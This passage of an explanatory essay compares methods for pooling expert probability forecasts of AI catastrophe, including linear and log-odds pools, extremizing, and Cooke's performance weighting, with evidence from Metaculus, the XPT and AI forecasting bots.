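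This is a strong argument for the mean, and it doesn't require the question to resolve. According to Neyman and Roughgarden, when there are more than two outcomes, the linear pool is the only method that leaves a unanimous forecast unchanged and makes the pooled probability of an event depend only on the probabilities people gave to that event. But the argument assumes the same weights for every cause. A government might reasonably want to give virologists more weight on engineered pandemics and computer scientists more weight on takeover, and then the means for the separate causes might no longer add up to the mean for the whole.

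### When each pool is exactly right

The mean is also the right answer if exactly one forecaster is right and nobody knows which. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, illustrate this with an ambiguous question about "Cambridge". If the probability of "yes" is 30% for the English city and 80% for the one in Massachusetts, and the question is equally likely to mean either, the overall probability of "yes" is 55%.

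For AI catastrophe, each city would correspond to a view of the world. The risk might be 0.12% if AI is a technology much like earlier ones, and 20% if it is something new. The mean then follows directly, but the argument leaves out every other view, including any that would support the LEAP experts' median of 5%. It also assumes that each view is equally likely. If the concerned group's view has only a 10% chance of being right, the weighted mean is 2.1%, close to the log-odds pool. In this example the linear pool is roughly 20% times the probability that the concerned group is right, and the dispute is about that probability.

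The log-odds pool is exactly right under stranger conditions. In the first urn story, the right answer was 80%, but the mean of Ada's and Ben's forecasts was 61%, and their log-odds pool is 67%. Both are too low because neither kind of averaging fully accounts for their having separate evidence. Tammet and colleagues show that the log-odds pool would be exactly right if both forecasters had exaggerated their evidence by doubling their log-odds. Ada's odds of 8 would become 64 and Ben's odds of 1/2 would become 1/4, so the pooled odds would be the square root of 64 × 1/4, which is 4, or 80%. Nobody has a particular reason to think that the skeptics and the concerned group have both exaggerated by a factor of two.

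A commenter on the LessWrong post gave a more natural case for the log-odds pool by simulating experts who all follow the same stream of news but stop at different random times. Whoever stopped last has the best forecast, but nobody knows who that is. Because everyone starts at 50%, those who have seen more news tend to have more extreme forecasts. The log-odds pool gives extreme forecasts more influence, and it beat the mean over a wide range of settings.

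But an extreme forecast does not always reflect more information. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who forecast the exact sequence of the next 20 coin flips. One gives every sequence the same probability, about one in a million, and the other gives a particular sequence 10%. The second expert must know something about the coin, even though 10% is much closer to 50% than one in a million is. The skeptics would say that their 0.12% reflects what they know about how hard it is to kill billions of people. The concerned group could answer that everyone starts from a tiny probability and that their 20% reflects what they have learned since.

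Two examples from the same discussion show that the forecasts alone cannot determine how they should be pooled. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which is absurd, while the log-odds pool is about 1 in 20 million. In the second, ten people forecast whether someone will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine reason from the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth has looked up the sequence, found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10. The mean and the log-odds pool are the same as in the lottery example, but here both are too low.

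### Matching the pool to a scoring rule

Neyman and Roughgarden instead derive the pool from a scoring rule. Suppose a client will pay an adviser according to a proper scoring rule. The adviser knows nothing about the subject, so she hires experts and pays each of them by the same rule, in proportion to their weights. Her profit is her own score minus the weighted average of theirs. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that each proper scoring rule has a matching pool that gives her the highest guaranteed profit, and that with this pool her profit is the same whatever happens. The matching pool is the mean for the Brier score and the log-odds pool for the logarithmic score.

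With the two groups as her experts, her profit would be:

| Her forecast | Brier, no catastrophe | Brier, catastrophe | Log, no catastrophe | Log, catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.06% (mean) | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.006 | 1.87 |
| 1.70% (log-odds pool) | 0.0197 | −0.147 | 0.095 | 0.095 |

Under the Brier score, reporting 1.7% earns her a little more if there is no catastrophe but loses her money if there is one. Under the logarithmic score, reporting 10.06% earns her a large profit if there is a catastrophe and almost none otherwise. The proof holds regardless of who is right, how much evidence the experts share, or how likely a catastrophe is.

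The matching pools keep their advantage only if the client pays after either outcome. If the client can pay only when humanity survives, her best report under either rule is zero, just as it is for a single forecaster.

Without an outcome to score, choosing a pooling method depends on judging which differences between probabilities matter. Neyman and Roughgarden argue that anyone who makes that judgment in choosing a scoring rule should apply it to pooling too. It would be odd to choose the logarithmic score because it separates 1% from 0.1%, then ignore that difference when combining forecasts. They also show that the pool matching a scoring rule is the forecast with the smallest average distance from the experts' forecasts, as measured by that rule. Anyone can calculate this distance without knowing the outcome, but a small distance doesn't show that the experts or their pool are close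 to the truth.

### Tests on resolved Metaculus questions

Researchers can compare the pools directly on questions that do resolve, but they need a score that depends on the probability itself. Tammet and colleagues prove that the mean and the log-odds pool of two forecasts always fall on the same side of 50%, so counting correct calls cannot tell them apart.

Results for 847 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, favor the log-odds pool. Half of the questions had at least 78 forecasters. The log penalty below is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so lower is better in every column:

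| Pool | Brier, recent forecasts weighted more | Log penalty, recent forecasts weighted more | Brier, equal weights | Log penalty, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds pool | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Mean | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.438 |

The differences between the pools are fairly small. Giving more weight to people who had recently updated their forecasts helped more than changing the formula, so the mean with those weights beat the log-odds pool without them. On a later set of 330 questions, the log-odds pool's lead over the median almost disappeared. The Brier scores were 0.090 for the log-odds pool, 0.091 for the median and 0.094 for the mean.

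The Metaculus data covered only forecasts from 1% to 99%, which is a worse problem for AI catastrophe. The skeptics' 0.12% lies outside that range, and the formulas differ most for forecasts close to zero. In 1978 David Seaver had 11 groups of four people answer 100 general-knowledge questions, and the mean and the log-odds pool did about equally well, but his experiment has the same weakness because the probabilities were all between 5% and 95%.

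A pool can also do well because it happens to correct a bias the forecasters share. Metaculus forecasters used to overestimate how often the answer would be "yes". One variant takes the geometric mean of the probabilities, which gives lower results than the log-odds pool. It had a Brier score of 0.114, better than all three formulas in the table, but its advantage over the log-odds pool disappeared in later data. For AI catastrophe, nobody can check whether the forecasters have a bias, or in which direction.

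Where there are past outcomes, researchers can use them to choose a formula instead of relying on argument. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), which combines forecasts from language models, learns the coefficients of both a linear and a log-odds pool from earlier forecasts. This method can't be used for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, because there is no record of past outcomes to learn from.

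### Forecasts close to zero

If one forecaster answers exactly zero, the log-odds pool is zero whatever the others answer. The linear pool gives no single participant this veto, which *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists as a disadvantage. For estimating the risk of a catastrophe, the lack of a veto is surely an advantage.

This problem arose in the XPT, where seven forecasts of AI extinction were exactly zero, which makes the log-odds pool of all 163 forecasts zero. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that six of the seven came from superforecasters. Leaving out the zeros, as Grilo did when averaging, removes the most skeptical people from the panel. Replacing each zero with a small number keeps them in, but someone has to choose a number that those forecasters did not give. Choosing one in a trillion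 instead of one in a million would nearly halve the pooled odds.

Estimates of very small probabilities can also depend heavily on how the organizers ask for them. The XPT's organizers surveyed 912 college graduates as well. The graduates' median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the organizers gave people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, including a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a newborn becomes US president, then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

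The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples, so it can't show which change mattered more. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a further test in which the organizers removed the lowest probabilities from the list. Several people chose the lowest one that remained. They may have meant only that the risk was very low, and used the list to judge what counts as a very low number. Karger also recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

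No pool can correct a change in format that moves everyone's answers. But when only some answers move, the pools change by very different amounts. If half of a panel answered 5% and the other half 1 in 15 million, the mean would be 2.5% and the log-odds pool about 0.006%, or 1 in 17,000. If the skeptics in the running example had expressed the same vague sense of "very unlikely" as one in a million instead of 0.12%, the log-odds pool would fall from 1.7% to 0.05%, while the mean would stay at 10%.

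It is unclear how much this affects the published expert forecasts. People who think about probabilities for a living are probably less swayed by a list of examples than the public is, but as of Karger's 2024 interview, the organizers had not repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts.

### The dispute over "Dissolving" AI Risk

The choice of average determined the headline result of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a widely discussed 2022 essay that put the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. Bates posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the name Froolow, after the Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk.

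Bates broke the risk into a chain of conditional steps and collected people's estimates for each step. He then combined different people's answers into many synthetic forecasts and multiplied the probabilities along each chain. About a third of the synthetic forecasts were below 1%, and 7.6% were above 35%. Their mean is 9.65%, while their log-odds pool is 1.6%.

A commenter who worked at the FTX Foundation pointed out in the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk* that the Future Fund's own estimates implied a risk of around 9% by 2100. The mean of the essay's data was roughly the same, but the log-odds pool was about a sixth of that figure, which made the Future Fund, the essay's intended audience, appear to have overestimated the risk.

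The long chain of steps makes the choice of average more important. Suppose three people give probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 10% for a single step. The mean is 3.7% and the log-odds pool is 1.0%. If we multiply the probabilities for two such steps, using every combination of answers, the mean of the products is 0.14% and their log-odds pool is 0.01%, so the ratio of the mean to the pool grows from less than 4 to about 14.

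The same commenter argued for the mean with a bet. Suppose the chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, with both equally likely. A win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. The mean is 25%, which gives an expected profit of $5, so the bet is worth taking. The log-odds pool is about 9%, and anyone who relied on it would turn the bet down.

Bates accepted that the mean was clearly better in examples like this and said he only weakly preferred the log-odds pool. He doubted there was a principled reason to use either for his synthetic forecasts, and said his main point was the wide spread of the results, which any single average hides. The commenter thought log-odds pooling was reasonable for combining experts' raw estimates of each step, but wanted to take the mean over the remaining uncertainty.

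Their disagreement depends on what a synthetic forecast represents. Bates presented the spread as a range of worlds we might live in, with a 33.2% chance that ours is one where the risk is below 1%. If that is literally true, the overall risk has to be the mean, 9.65%, for the same reason that the answer was 55% in the example of the two Cambridges. If the synthetic forecasts are only opinions, log-odds pooling remains an option, but then having a third of them below 1% does not mean there is a one-in-three chance that the real risk is that low.

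## Extremizing: making the pooled forecast more confident

The mean, the median and the log-odds pool can't go beyond the most extreme forecast on the panel, even when the forecasters' combined evidence would justify more confidence than any of them has alone. Extremizing corrects for this by moving the pooled forecast further from a starting point, usually 50%. To move it away from 50%, the organizer multiplies the pool's log-odds by a factor above 1.

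In the first urn story, the log-odds pool of Ada's and Ben's forecasts was 67%, or odds of 2, but the right answer was 80%. Doubling the log-odds squares the odds to 4, which is 80%.

### Why an average of good forecasts is too timid

Suppose three people each draw one ball from the urn in private. Anyone who draws a red ball says 67%, and anyone who draws a white one says 33%. All three are perfectly calibrated, since the urn is red in two thirds of the cases in which they say 67%. But their average is not:

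| Red balls drawn | Mean or log-odds pool | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 89% |
| 2 | 56% | 67% |
| 1 | 44% | 33% |
| 0 | 33% | 11% |

Three red balls give odds of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, or 89%, but any average of three 67% forecasts is 67%. Tripling the average log-odds gives the correct probability in every row.

Ranjan and Gneiting proved a general version of this in 2010. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) summarizes their result as showing that any weighted mean of calibrated forecasts is underconfident. According to *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), the underconfidence grows as the forecasters disagree more. But the argument requires forecasters whose own confidence is about right. Nobody can check that for either group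 here, so the wide gap between 0.12% and 20% doesn't by itself justify a lot of extremizing.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues explain in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) why real forecasts show the same pattern. One reason is that random errors have more room on one side than the other when a probability is close to 0 or 1. Suppose the best available estimate is 1%, and one forecaster's odds are ten times too high while another's are ten times too low. Their forecasts are 9.2% and 0.1%, which have a mean of 4.6%. The log-odds pool is still 1%, so this problem affects only the mean.

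The other reason affects every kind of average. A sensible forecaster knows that other people have information she lacks, so she stays closer to 50% than her own evidence suggests. This is good practice for an individual, but the group has much of the information that each member is missing. If ten people start at 50%, each finds a separate piece of evidence, and all of them say 60%, then each piece has multiplied the odds by 1.5. Together, the ten pieces raise the odds to about 58 to 1, or a probability of 98%.

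### Choosing the factor

The most direct way to choose the factor is to find the one that would have scored best on resolved questions. Baron and colleagues did this for 80 political questions with two possible answers, splitting the forecasters on each question by self-rated expertise. The best factor for the mean was 2.43 among the more expert half and 3.08 among the less expert half. For the median, which random errors distort less, the best factors were 1.78 and 2.34. The less expert half presumably needed more extremizing because each forecaster knew less and stayed closer to 50%. Extremizing lowered the Brier score of their mean forecast from 0.196 to 0.139, slightly better than the more expert half's 0.148 after extremizing.

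Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) instead applied a factor to the log-odds pool in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, using forecasts from over 1,300 experts. *Aggregating forecasts*, a forum post that reviews their results, gives a range of 1.161 to 3.921 for the factor that minimizes the Brier score. That much uncertainty may be tolerable for ordinary political questions, but for the two groups' log-odds pool of 1.7%, the low end of the range gives 0.9% and the high end gives about 1 in 8 million.

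An extremizing factor can also come from a model of what the forecasters know. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar represent all the information that will decide an event as a line, and each expert sees some portions of it. The right factor depends on how much each expert sees and how much of that the others see too. If two experts each see 30% of the line, the paper's formula, which uses a scale similar to log-odds, gives a factor of 2.65 when they share nothing, 1.44 when they share half of what they know, 1.06 when they share nine tenths, and exactly 1, meaning no extremizing, when they share everything.

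An organizer rarely knows how much the forecasters share. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, therefore look for the factor that gives the best guarantee in the worst case. For n forecasters, their factor is

d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1).

The extremizing factor is about 1.29 for two forecasters and 1.42 for three, and it approaches √3, about 1.73, for large groups. In one example, American economic growth has averaged 3% a year, and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1% for next year. The average prediction is 1.3%. Extremizing multiplies its distance from the historical 3% by 1.42, which lowers the forecast to about 0.6%.

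The factor is a compromise between two extremes. If all the forecasters have the same information, the organizer should not extremize, but if their information is entirely separate, the factor may need to be as large as the number of forecasters. With two forecasters, the plain average is guaranteed to deliver at least 71% of the improvement over the starting point that someone with all the information would achieve, and extremizing raises this guarantee to 76%.

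The guarantee requires the forecasters to share a starting point that the organizer knows. Their information must also have diminishing returns, so that each new piece is worth less to someone who already has the others. This excludes facts that are useful only in combination, like the two halves of a password. The proof covers extremizing the mean of estimates of quantities such as economic growth, with accuracy measured by squared error. Applying the factor to the log-odds of a probability goes beyond what Neyman and Roughgarden proved.

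### The starting point decides the result

Multiplying log-odds by a factor moves a forecast away from 50% because a probability of 50% has log-odds of zero. To move it away from some other starting point with log-odds s, the formula is

new log-odds = s + d × (pooled log-odds − s).

*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) argues that extremizing should start from the probability everyone would give before looking at their own evidence. It rains on about 10% of days in Phoenix, Arizona, so forecasters who say 30% must have seen signs of rain. If each has seen different signs, the pooled forecast should be above 30%. Extremizing a 30% forecast by a factor of 1.73 raises it to 54% when the starting point is 10%, but lowers it to 19% when the starting point is 50%.

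The choice of starting point makes an even bigger difference for AI catastrophe. Here is what happens to the two groups' log-odds pool of 1.7%. The last column uses a factor of 2, which would be correct if the two groups had entirely separate evidence:

| Starting point | Factor 1.29 | Factor 1.73 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.53% | 0.09% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 0.44% | 0.27% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
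| 0.1% | 3.8% | 12% | 23% |
| 0.01% | 7.2% | 43% | 75% |

Extremizing by a factor of 1.73 from the usual starting point of 50% gives 0.09%, which is lower than even the skeptics' forecast. Starting from 0.1% instead gives 12%.

A lower starting point leads to a higher forecast because extremizing moves the pooled forecast further from where the forecasters began. If everyone began at 0.1%, a pool of 1.7% means that their evidence, on balance, pointed toward catastrophe, and combining separate pieces of such evidence should raise the forecast further. If everyone began at 50%, the same 1.7% means that the evidence pointed strongly the other way, so combining it should lower the forecast further.

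The usual extremizing formula can give strange results for unlikely events. It pushes forecasts away from 50%, so a factor of 1.73 lowers the concerned group's forecast from 20% to 8%. This treats their warning of a one-in-five risk as an underconfident prediction that no catastrophe will happen. Pushing the forecast away from 0.1% instead, by the same factor, raises it to 93%.

Few people would start from an even chance that AI destroys civilization this century, so 50% is hard to defend as a starting point. Choosing a replacement is much harder, since the skeptics may favor a very low number and the concerned group something like 10%. This choice matters more than the choice of extremizing factor, and no outcome will ever show which starting point was right.

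On ordinary questions, past outcomes can help forecasters choose how to extremize. For 899 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, with recent forecasts weighted more, extremizing the log-odds pool from 50% by Neyman and Roughgarden's factor improved its Brier score from 0.116 to 0.111, about as good as a factor fitted to those same questions. Extremizing from 36%, the share of the questions that resolved "yes", improved the score to 0.106. Nobody could have known that share exactly beforehand, but forecasters can make a good guess on a site with hundreds of resolved questions. There is no comparable set of resolved questions about AI catastrophe.

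Another suggestion is to ask people who are well calibrated but know little about the subject, and use their answer as the experts' starting point. The XPT's survey of college graduates, who had no particular training in calibration, suggests how this could go wrong. If their median of 2% for extinction caused by AI were the starting point, extremizing by a factor of 1.73 would lower the two groups' pooled forecast from 1.7% to 1.5%. The same factor would raise it to 99.6% if the starting point were the follow-up survey's median of 1 in 30 million.

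### Evidence that forecasters share

Extremizing also assumes that the forecasters have at least some separate evidence. When they share evidence, the right correction can be to make the pooled forecast less confident. In an example adapted from Lichtendahl and colleagues, two analysts estimate the chance that the next borrower will default. Both start at 50%, treating every possible default rate as equally likely, and each sees the records of two past borrowers. The first sees two defaults and says 75%. The second sees one default and one repayment and says 50%. The mean is 62.5%.

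If the four records are all different, there are three defaults among four borrowers, and the correct forecast is 67%, more extreme than the mean. If the analysts have one record in common, it must be a default, because the first analyst saw only defaults. There are then two defaults among three borrowers, and the correct forecast is 60%. The mean is too high in this case because it counts the shared default twice.

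The skeptics and the concerned group are probably closer to the second case. They had debated each other before giving their final forecasts, and most of the evidence about AI risk is public. Some is private, since employees of AI companies see models before release, and a participant may also have found an argument persuasive for reasons that never came up in the debate. But if a debate succeeds in sharing what each side knows, there is less reason to extremize afterward. After Ada and Ben compare notes, both say 80%. Doubling the log-odds of that forecast would count their six draws twice and give 94%.

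Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar's method seems well suited to a question that never resolves, because it needs no past outcomes. It estimates how much the forecasters know, and how much of that they share, from the forecasts themselves. But their model assumes that people disagree only because they have different information, so widely spread forecasts are a sign that the forecasters share little. An analyst who applied the method to forecasts of 0.12% and 20% would attribute the whole gap to separate evidence, including any part that comes from different assumptions.

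If the two groups began from different assumptions, we have no common starting point to extremize from. Suppose the skeptics began at 0.1%, the concerned group began at 10%, and each then found separate evidence that moved them to their present forecasts. The skeptics' evidence multiplied their odds by 1.2, and the concerned group's multiplied theirs by 2.25. Together, the evidence multiplies anyone's odds by 2.7, so after sharing everything, the skeptics should say 0.27% and the concerned group 23%. Both forecasts would rise, but they would remain about as far apart in log-odds as they were at the beginning, and we could not use an extremizing factor to choose between them.

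It is also unclear whether either group is too timid. Baron and colleagues acknowledge that the known biases in human judgment mostly run toward overconfidence, which could cancel or reverse the need to extremize. They later found cases where the best factor was below 1, apparently because the original forecasts were much too extreme. *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports Hora's result that the mean of overconfident forecasts can be better calibrated than the individual forecasts, because averaging moderates them. If both groups were overconfident and the right factor was 0.5, the pooled forecast would rise from 1.7% to 12%, even with a starting point of 50%.

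### Recalibrating AI forecasters

Some of the best recent evidence for extremizing comes from AI forecasting systems, which can answer many questions that resolve soon. In Metaculus's tournaments for forecasting bots in the first half of 2025, recalibrating the bots' forecasts improved their Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that combines ten forecasts by language-model agents. The paper found that language models tend to hedge toward 50%. One model was asked whether a 14-year-old swimming record would be broken within a month. It calculated that the chance was about 0.13% in any given week, or roughly 0.6% in a month. It still forecast 3%, partly because the Olympics were about to start and partly, in its own account,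 as a hedge against unknowns.

To correct this hedging, Alur and colleagues use Platt scaling, which multiplies a forecast's log-odds by one number and can add another, called the shift. They prove that the usual extremizing formula is equivalent to Platt scaling of a log-odds pool with no shift. Adding a shift has the same effect as choosing the probability to extremize from. For example, extremizing from 0.1% by a factor of 1.73 multiplies the log-odds by 1.73 and adds about 5.1. With enough resolved questions, developers can fit both numbers without arguing about where the forecasters began.

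In their tests, Alur and colleagues left the shift at zero. On questions from ForecastBench, a public test for AI forecasters, they compared several ways of choosing the factor:

| Factor for Platt scaling | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.1140 |
| 1.73, following Neyman and Roughgarden | 0.1076 |
| Fitted to other questions in the same set | 0.1071 |
| Fitted to a different set of questions | 0.1104 |

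Fitting the correction to a different set of questions lost about half the improvement, even though both sets were ordinary resolved questions. The best factor also depends on who is forecasting. On the same questions, it was 2.27 for the AI system and 1.72 for superforecasters. A factor that corrects one language model's hedging is therefore weak evidence about the right factor for a panel of skeptics and concerned experts, or even for a newer model that hedges differently.

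The problem of transfer is worse for small probabilities. Most of the improvement in Alur and colleagues' tests came from forecasts between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%. If no catastrophe happens, lowering a forecast from 1.7% to 0.09% improves the Brier score by only 0.0003, so an extremizing factor can perform well on ForecastBench and still be badly wrong for rare events. Even with a score that is sensitive to small probabilities, telling these two forecasts apart would take a lot of data, because events happen about once in 59 cases at 1.7% and once in 1,100 at 0.09%.

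Many prize winners in Metaculus's fall 2025 bot tournament also set a minimum and a maximum for their bots' forecasts. This was more common among the top 15 winners (47%) than among the lower half (29%), probably because a bot that misreads a single question and is almost certain of the wrong answer can lose a season's gains. A minimum of 1% may be sensible in a tournament, but it would prevent a bot from agreeing with the skeptics' 0.12%.

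## Weighting forecasters by their track record

Performance weighting gives more influence to people who have scored well on resolved questions, so unlike averaging or extremizing, it requires knowing who made each forecast. The weights matter a great deal when the skeptics' forecast is 0.12% and the concerned group's is 20%. Moving a tenth of the weight from the skeptics to the concerned group raises the mean by about two percentage points, or 17 times the skeptics' forecast.

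### Cooke's classical model

The best-known form of performance weighting is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke began developing in the 1980s. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) lists its uses in nuclear safety, food-borne disease, melting ice sheets and the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. Many of these hazards are rare or slow, so decisions about them have to be made before the outcome is known.

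Experts in such a study answer questions about the hazard and seed questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. One study of food-borne illness asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which are her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. If she is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers will fall below her low values, 45% between low and middle, 45% between middle and high, and 5% above her high values. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄, and call the shares she actually gets on M seed questions s₁ to s₄. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, measure the distance between them as

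I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + … + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄).

Her calibration score C is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would end up at least this far from the expected shares through bad luck. With enough questions, it is approximately

C = P(χ² ≥ 2M · I(s, p)),

where χ² follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With ten seed questions, the best possible score is 0.83, for an expert who has one answer below her range, one above it and four on each side of her middle value. If three answers fall below her range and three above, she scores about 0.002.

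Very wide ranges would capture most answers but tell the analyst little, so a second score rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst takes a range slightly wider than the span of everyone's answers and works out the share of it, r₁ to r₄, that each of the expert's four intervals covers. Her information score K is the average over the questions of

p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + … + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄).

K is zero if an expert spreads her probability evenly over the whole range. Her weight is proportional to C × K, or zero if C falls below a cutoff. The pooled forecast is the weighted average of the experts' distributions, and the analyst usually chooses the cutoff that gives it the best combined score on the seed questions.

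An online course from TU Delft works through a fictional case with three experts and five seed questions:

| Expert | Answers outside her range | Calibration score | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 0.00004 | 1.42 | 0.007% |
| B | 1 of 5 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 43% |
| C | 2 of 5 | 0.33 | 1.35 | 57% |

Expert A loses almost all influence because A's narrow ranges never contained the correct answer. Expert C gets more weight than B despite missing more answers, because C's ranges were much narrower and five questions are too few to show that C is overconfident.

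### Do the weights work on other questions?

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked whether the method gives experts a reason to answer each question honestly, and how well it performs on questions the analyst did not use to set the weights.

Hanea and Nane say only that the weights are asymptotically proper, meaning that honesty is sure to be an expert's best strategy as the number of seed questions grows very large. With a realistic number, an expert can gain by getting some questions wrong on purpose. Suppose her cautious ranges capture all 20 answers, with ten on each side of her middle values. Her calibration score is 0.24. If she instead gives absurd ranges for two questions, so that one answer falls below its range and one above, and the other 18 still split evenly, her score rises to 1.

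Clemen believed that performance weights had no significant advantage over equal weights on questions other than the seed questions, and Cooke (2008) considered this the most important issue he had raised. Analysts can rarely check this on the hazards themselves, so Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi split the seed questions from 49 studies with 530 experts. They set the weights on about 80% of each study's questions, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for the possible splits. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance weights winning in at least 42 studies would be less than one in five million.

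Performance weighting helps mostly by narrowing the ranges. The performance-weighted pools had slightly worse calibration scores than the equally weighted ones, averaging 0.43 against 0.54, but their narrower ranges more than made up for it. For single best estimates, simply averaging the experts' middle values gave a typical error 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool and 1.46 times that of an equally weighted pool of their full distributions. Most of the improvement over simple averaging therefore came from asking experts how uncertain they were, and weighting cut the remaining error by only about 12%.

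Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck. They shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, creating imaginary experts with answers from many different people. If the differences were luck, real panels would look like shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels, which should happen by chance in only two or three studies. This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others at judging their own uncertainty. About three quarters of the experts failed a standard statistical test of calibration.

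Cooke and colleagues conclude that their tests support the method in general but not any specific set of weights. In one study of ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, the researchers varied which 13 questions they used to set the weights. Seven of the experts each had all the weight with some sets of questions and none with others.

Question format is also a problem, because the classical model is for quantities, such as meters of sea-level rise. Analysts have hardly ever used the version for yes-or-no events, which needs many more seed questions. Hanea and Nane advise asking seed questions in the same format as the questions of interest, because they see no reason to think skill at one type of task transfers to another. In two studies, experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how those quantities depend on each other.

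When a hazard is new, the seed questions have to be about a different subject. To study a parasite in a species of oyster for which there were no data, analysts used seed questions about other combinations of parasites and oysters. The equivalent for an AI catastrophe is much less clear. Seed questions could cover AI test scores, past pandemics or the spread of earlier technologies, and different forecasters might do well on each.

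### What weighting would have to assume

A government that wanted to weight the skeptics and the concerned group by their track records would need all of the following to be true:

- Some of the forecasters are measurably better than others.
- Being better at forecasts for the next year or two also makes them better at forecasts for 2100.
- Being better at forecasting ordinary events also makes them better at forecasting unprecedented ones.
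- The better forecasters hold different views about catastrophe. Otherwise, giving them more weight changes nothing.

Mathematical guarantees cannot replace these assumptions. Neyman and Roughgarden, in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, give a procedure that adjusts the weights in a log-odds pool after each outcome. Over T questions, its expected total score falls short of the best fixed weights by an amount that grows about as fast as √(T log T), so the shortfall per question shrinks toward zero. But the guarantee applies only to questions whose outcomes the procedure observes, and it requires forecasters who are at least roughly calibrated. Otherwise, one expert's near-zero forecast of something that then happens can worsen the pool's score by more than later questions could ever make up.

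### Accuracy and views on risk in the XPT

The most direct evidence comes from the XPT. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the participants' 2022 forecasts with the outcomes. The questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

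The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. That is about the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and it was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had nearly identical scores.

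Skill still mattered in deciding whom to invite. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. But among those good enough to take part, taking the median forecast was far more useful than picking the best group. It improved on individual accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the groups.

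Individual participants also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended current trends. The median forecast probably did slightly better than the no-change formula, but not better than the trend formula. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or about unlikely events that did not happen.

A formula that assumes no change is a problem for performance weighting. It gives catastrophe a probability of zero and will have a perfect record on that question until a catastrophe happens. An organizer who weighted strictly by past scores would have to give it substantial weight, and in a log-odds pool any positive weight would bring the pooled forecast to zero. People could rightly object that the formula uses no information about AI, but that objection judges forecasters by something other than their scores.

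The institute also compared participants' accuracy with their forecasts of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. To see what this does to a pool, write the weighted mean of n forecasts as

w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ = ordinary mean + n × cov(w, p),

where cov(w, p) is the covariance between the weights and the forecasts. If more accurate people get more weight but give neither higher nor lower forecasts than everyone else, the covariance is zero and the weighted mean equals the ordinary one. Weights based on these 38 questions would therefore leave the panel's mean roughly where it was.

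Noisy scores could still hide a real relationship between skill and views on risk. With 169 participants, a correlation needs to be above about 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance. If skill accounted for only a tenth of the variation in scores and luck for the rest, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.1, which is too small to detect. But an organizer would need to detect the relationship to use it to set weights.

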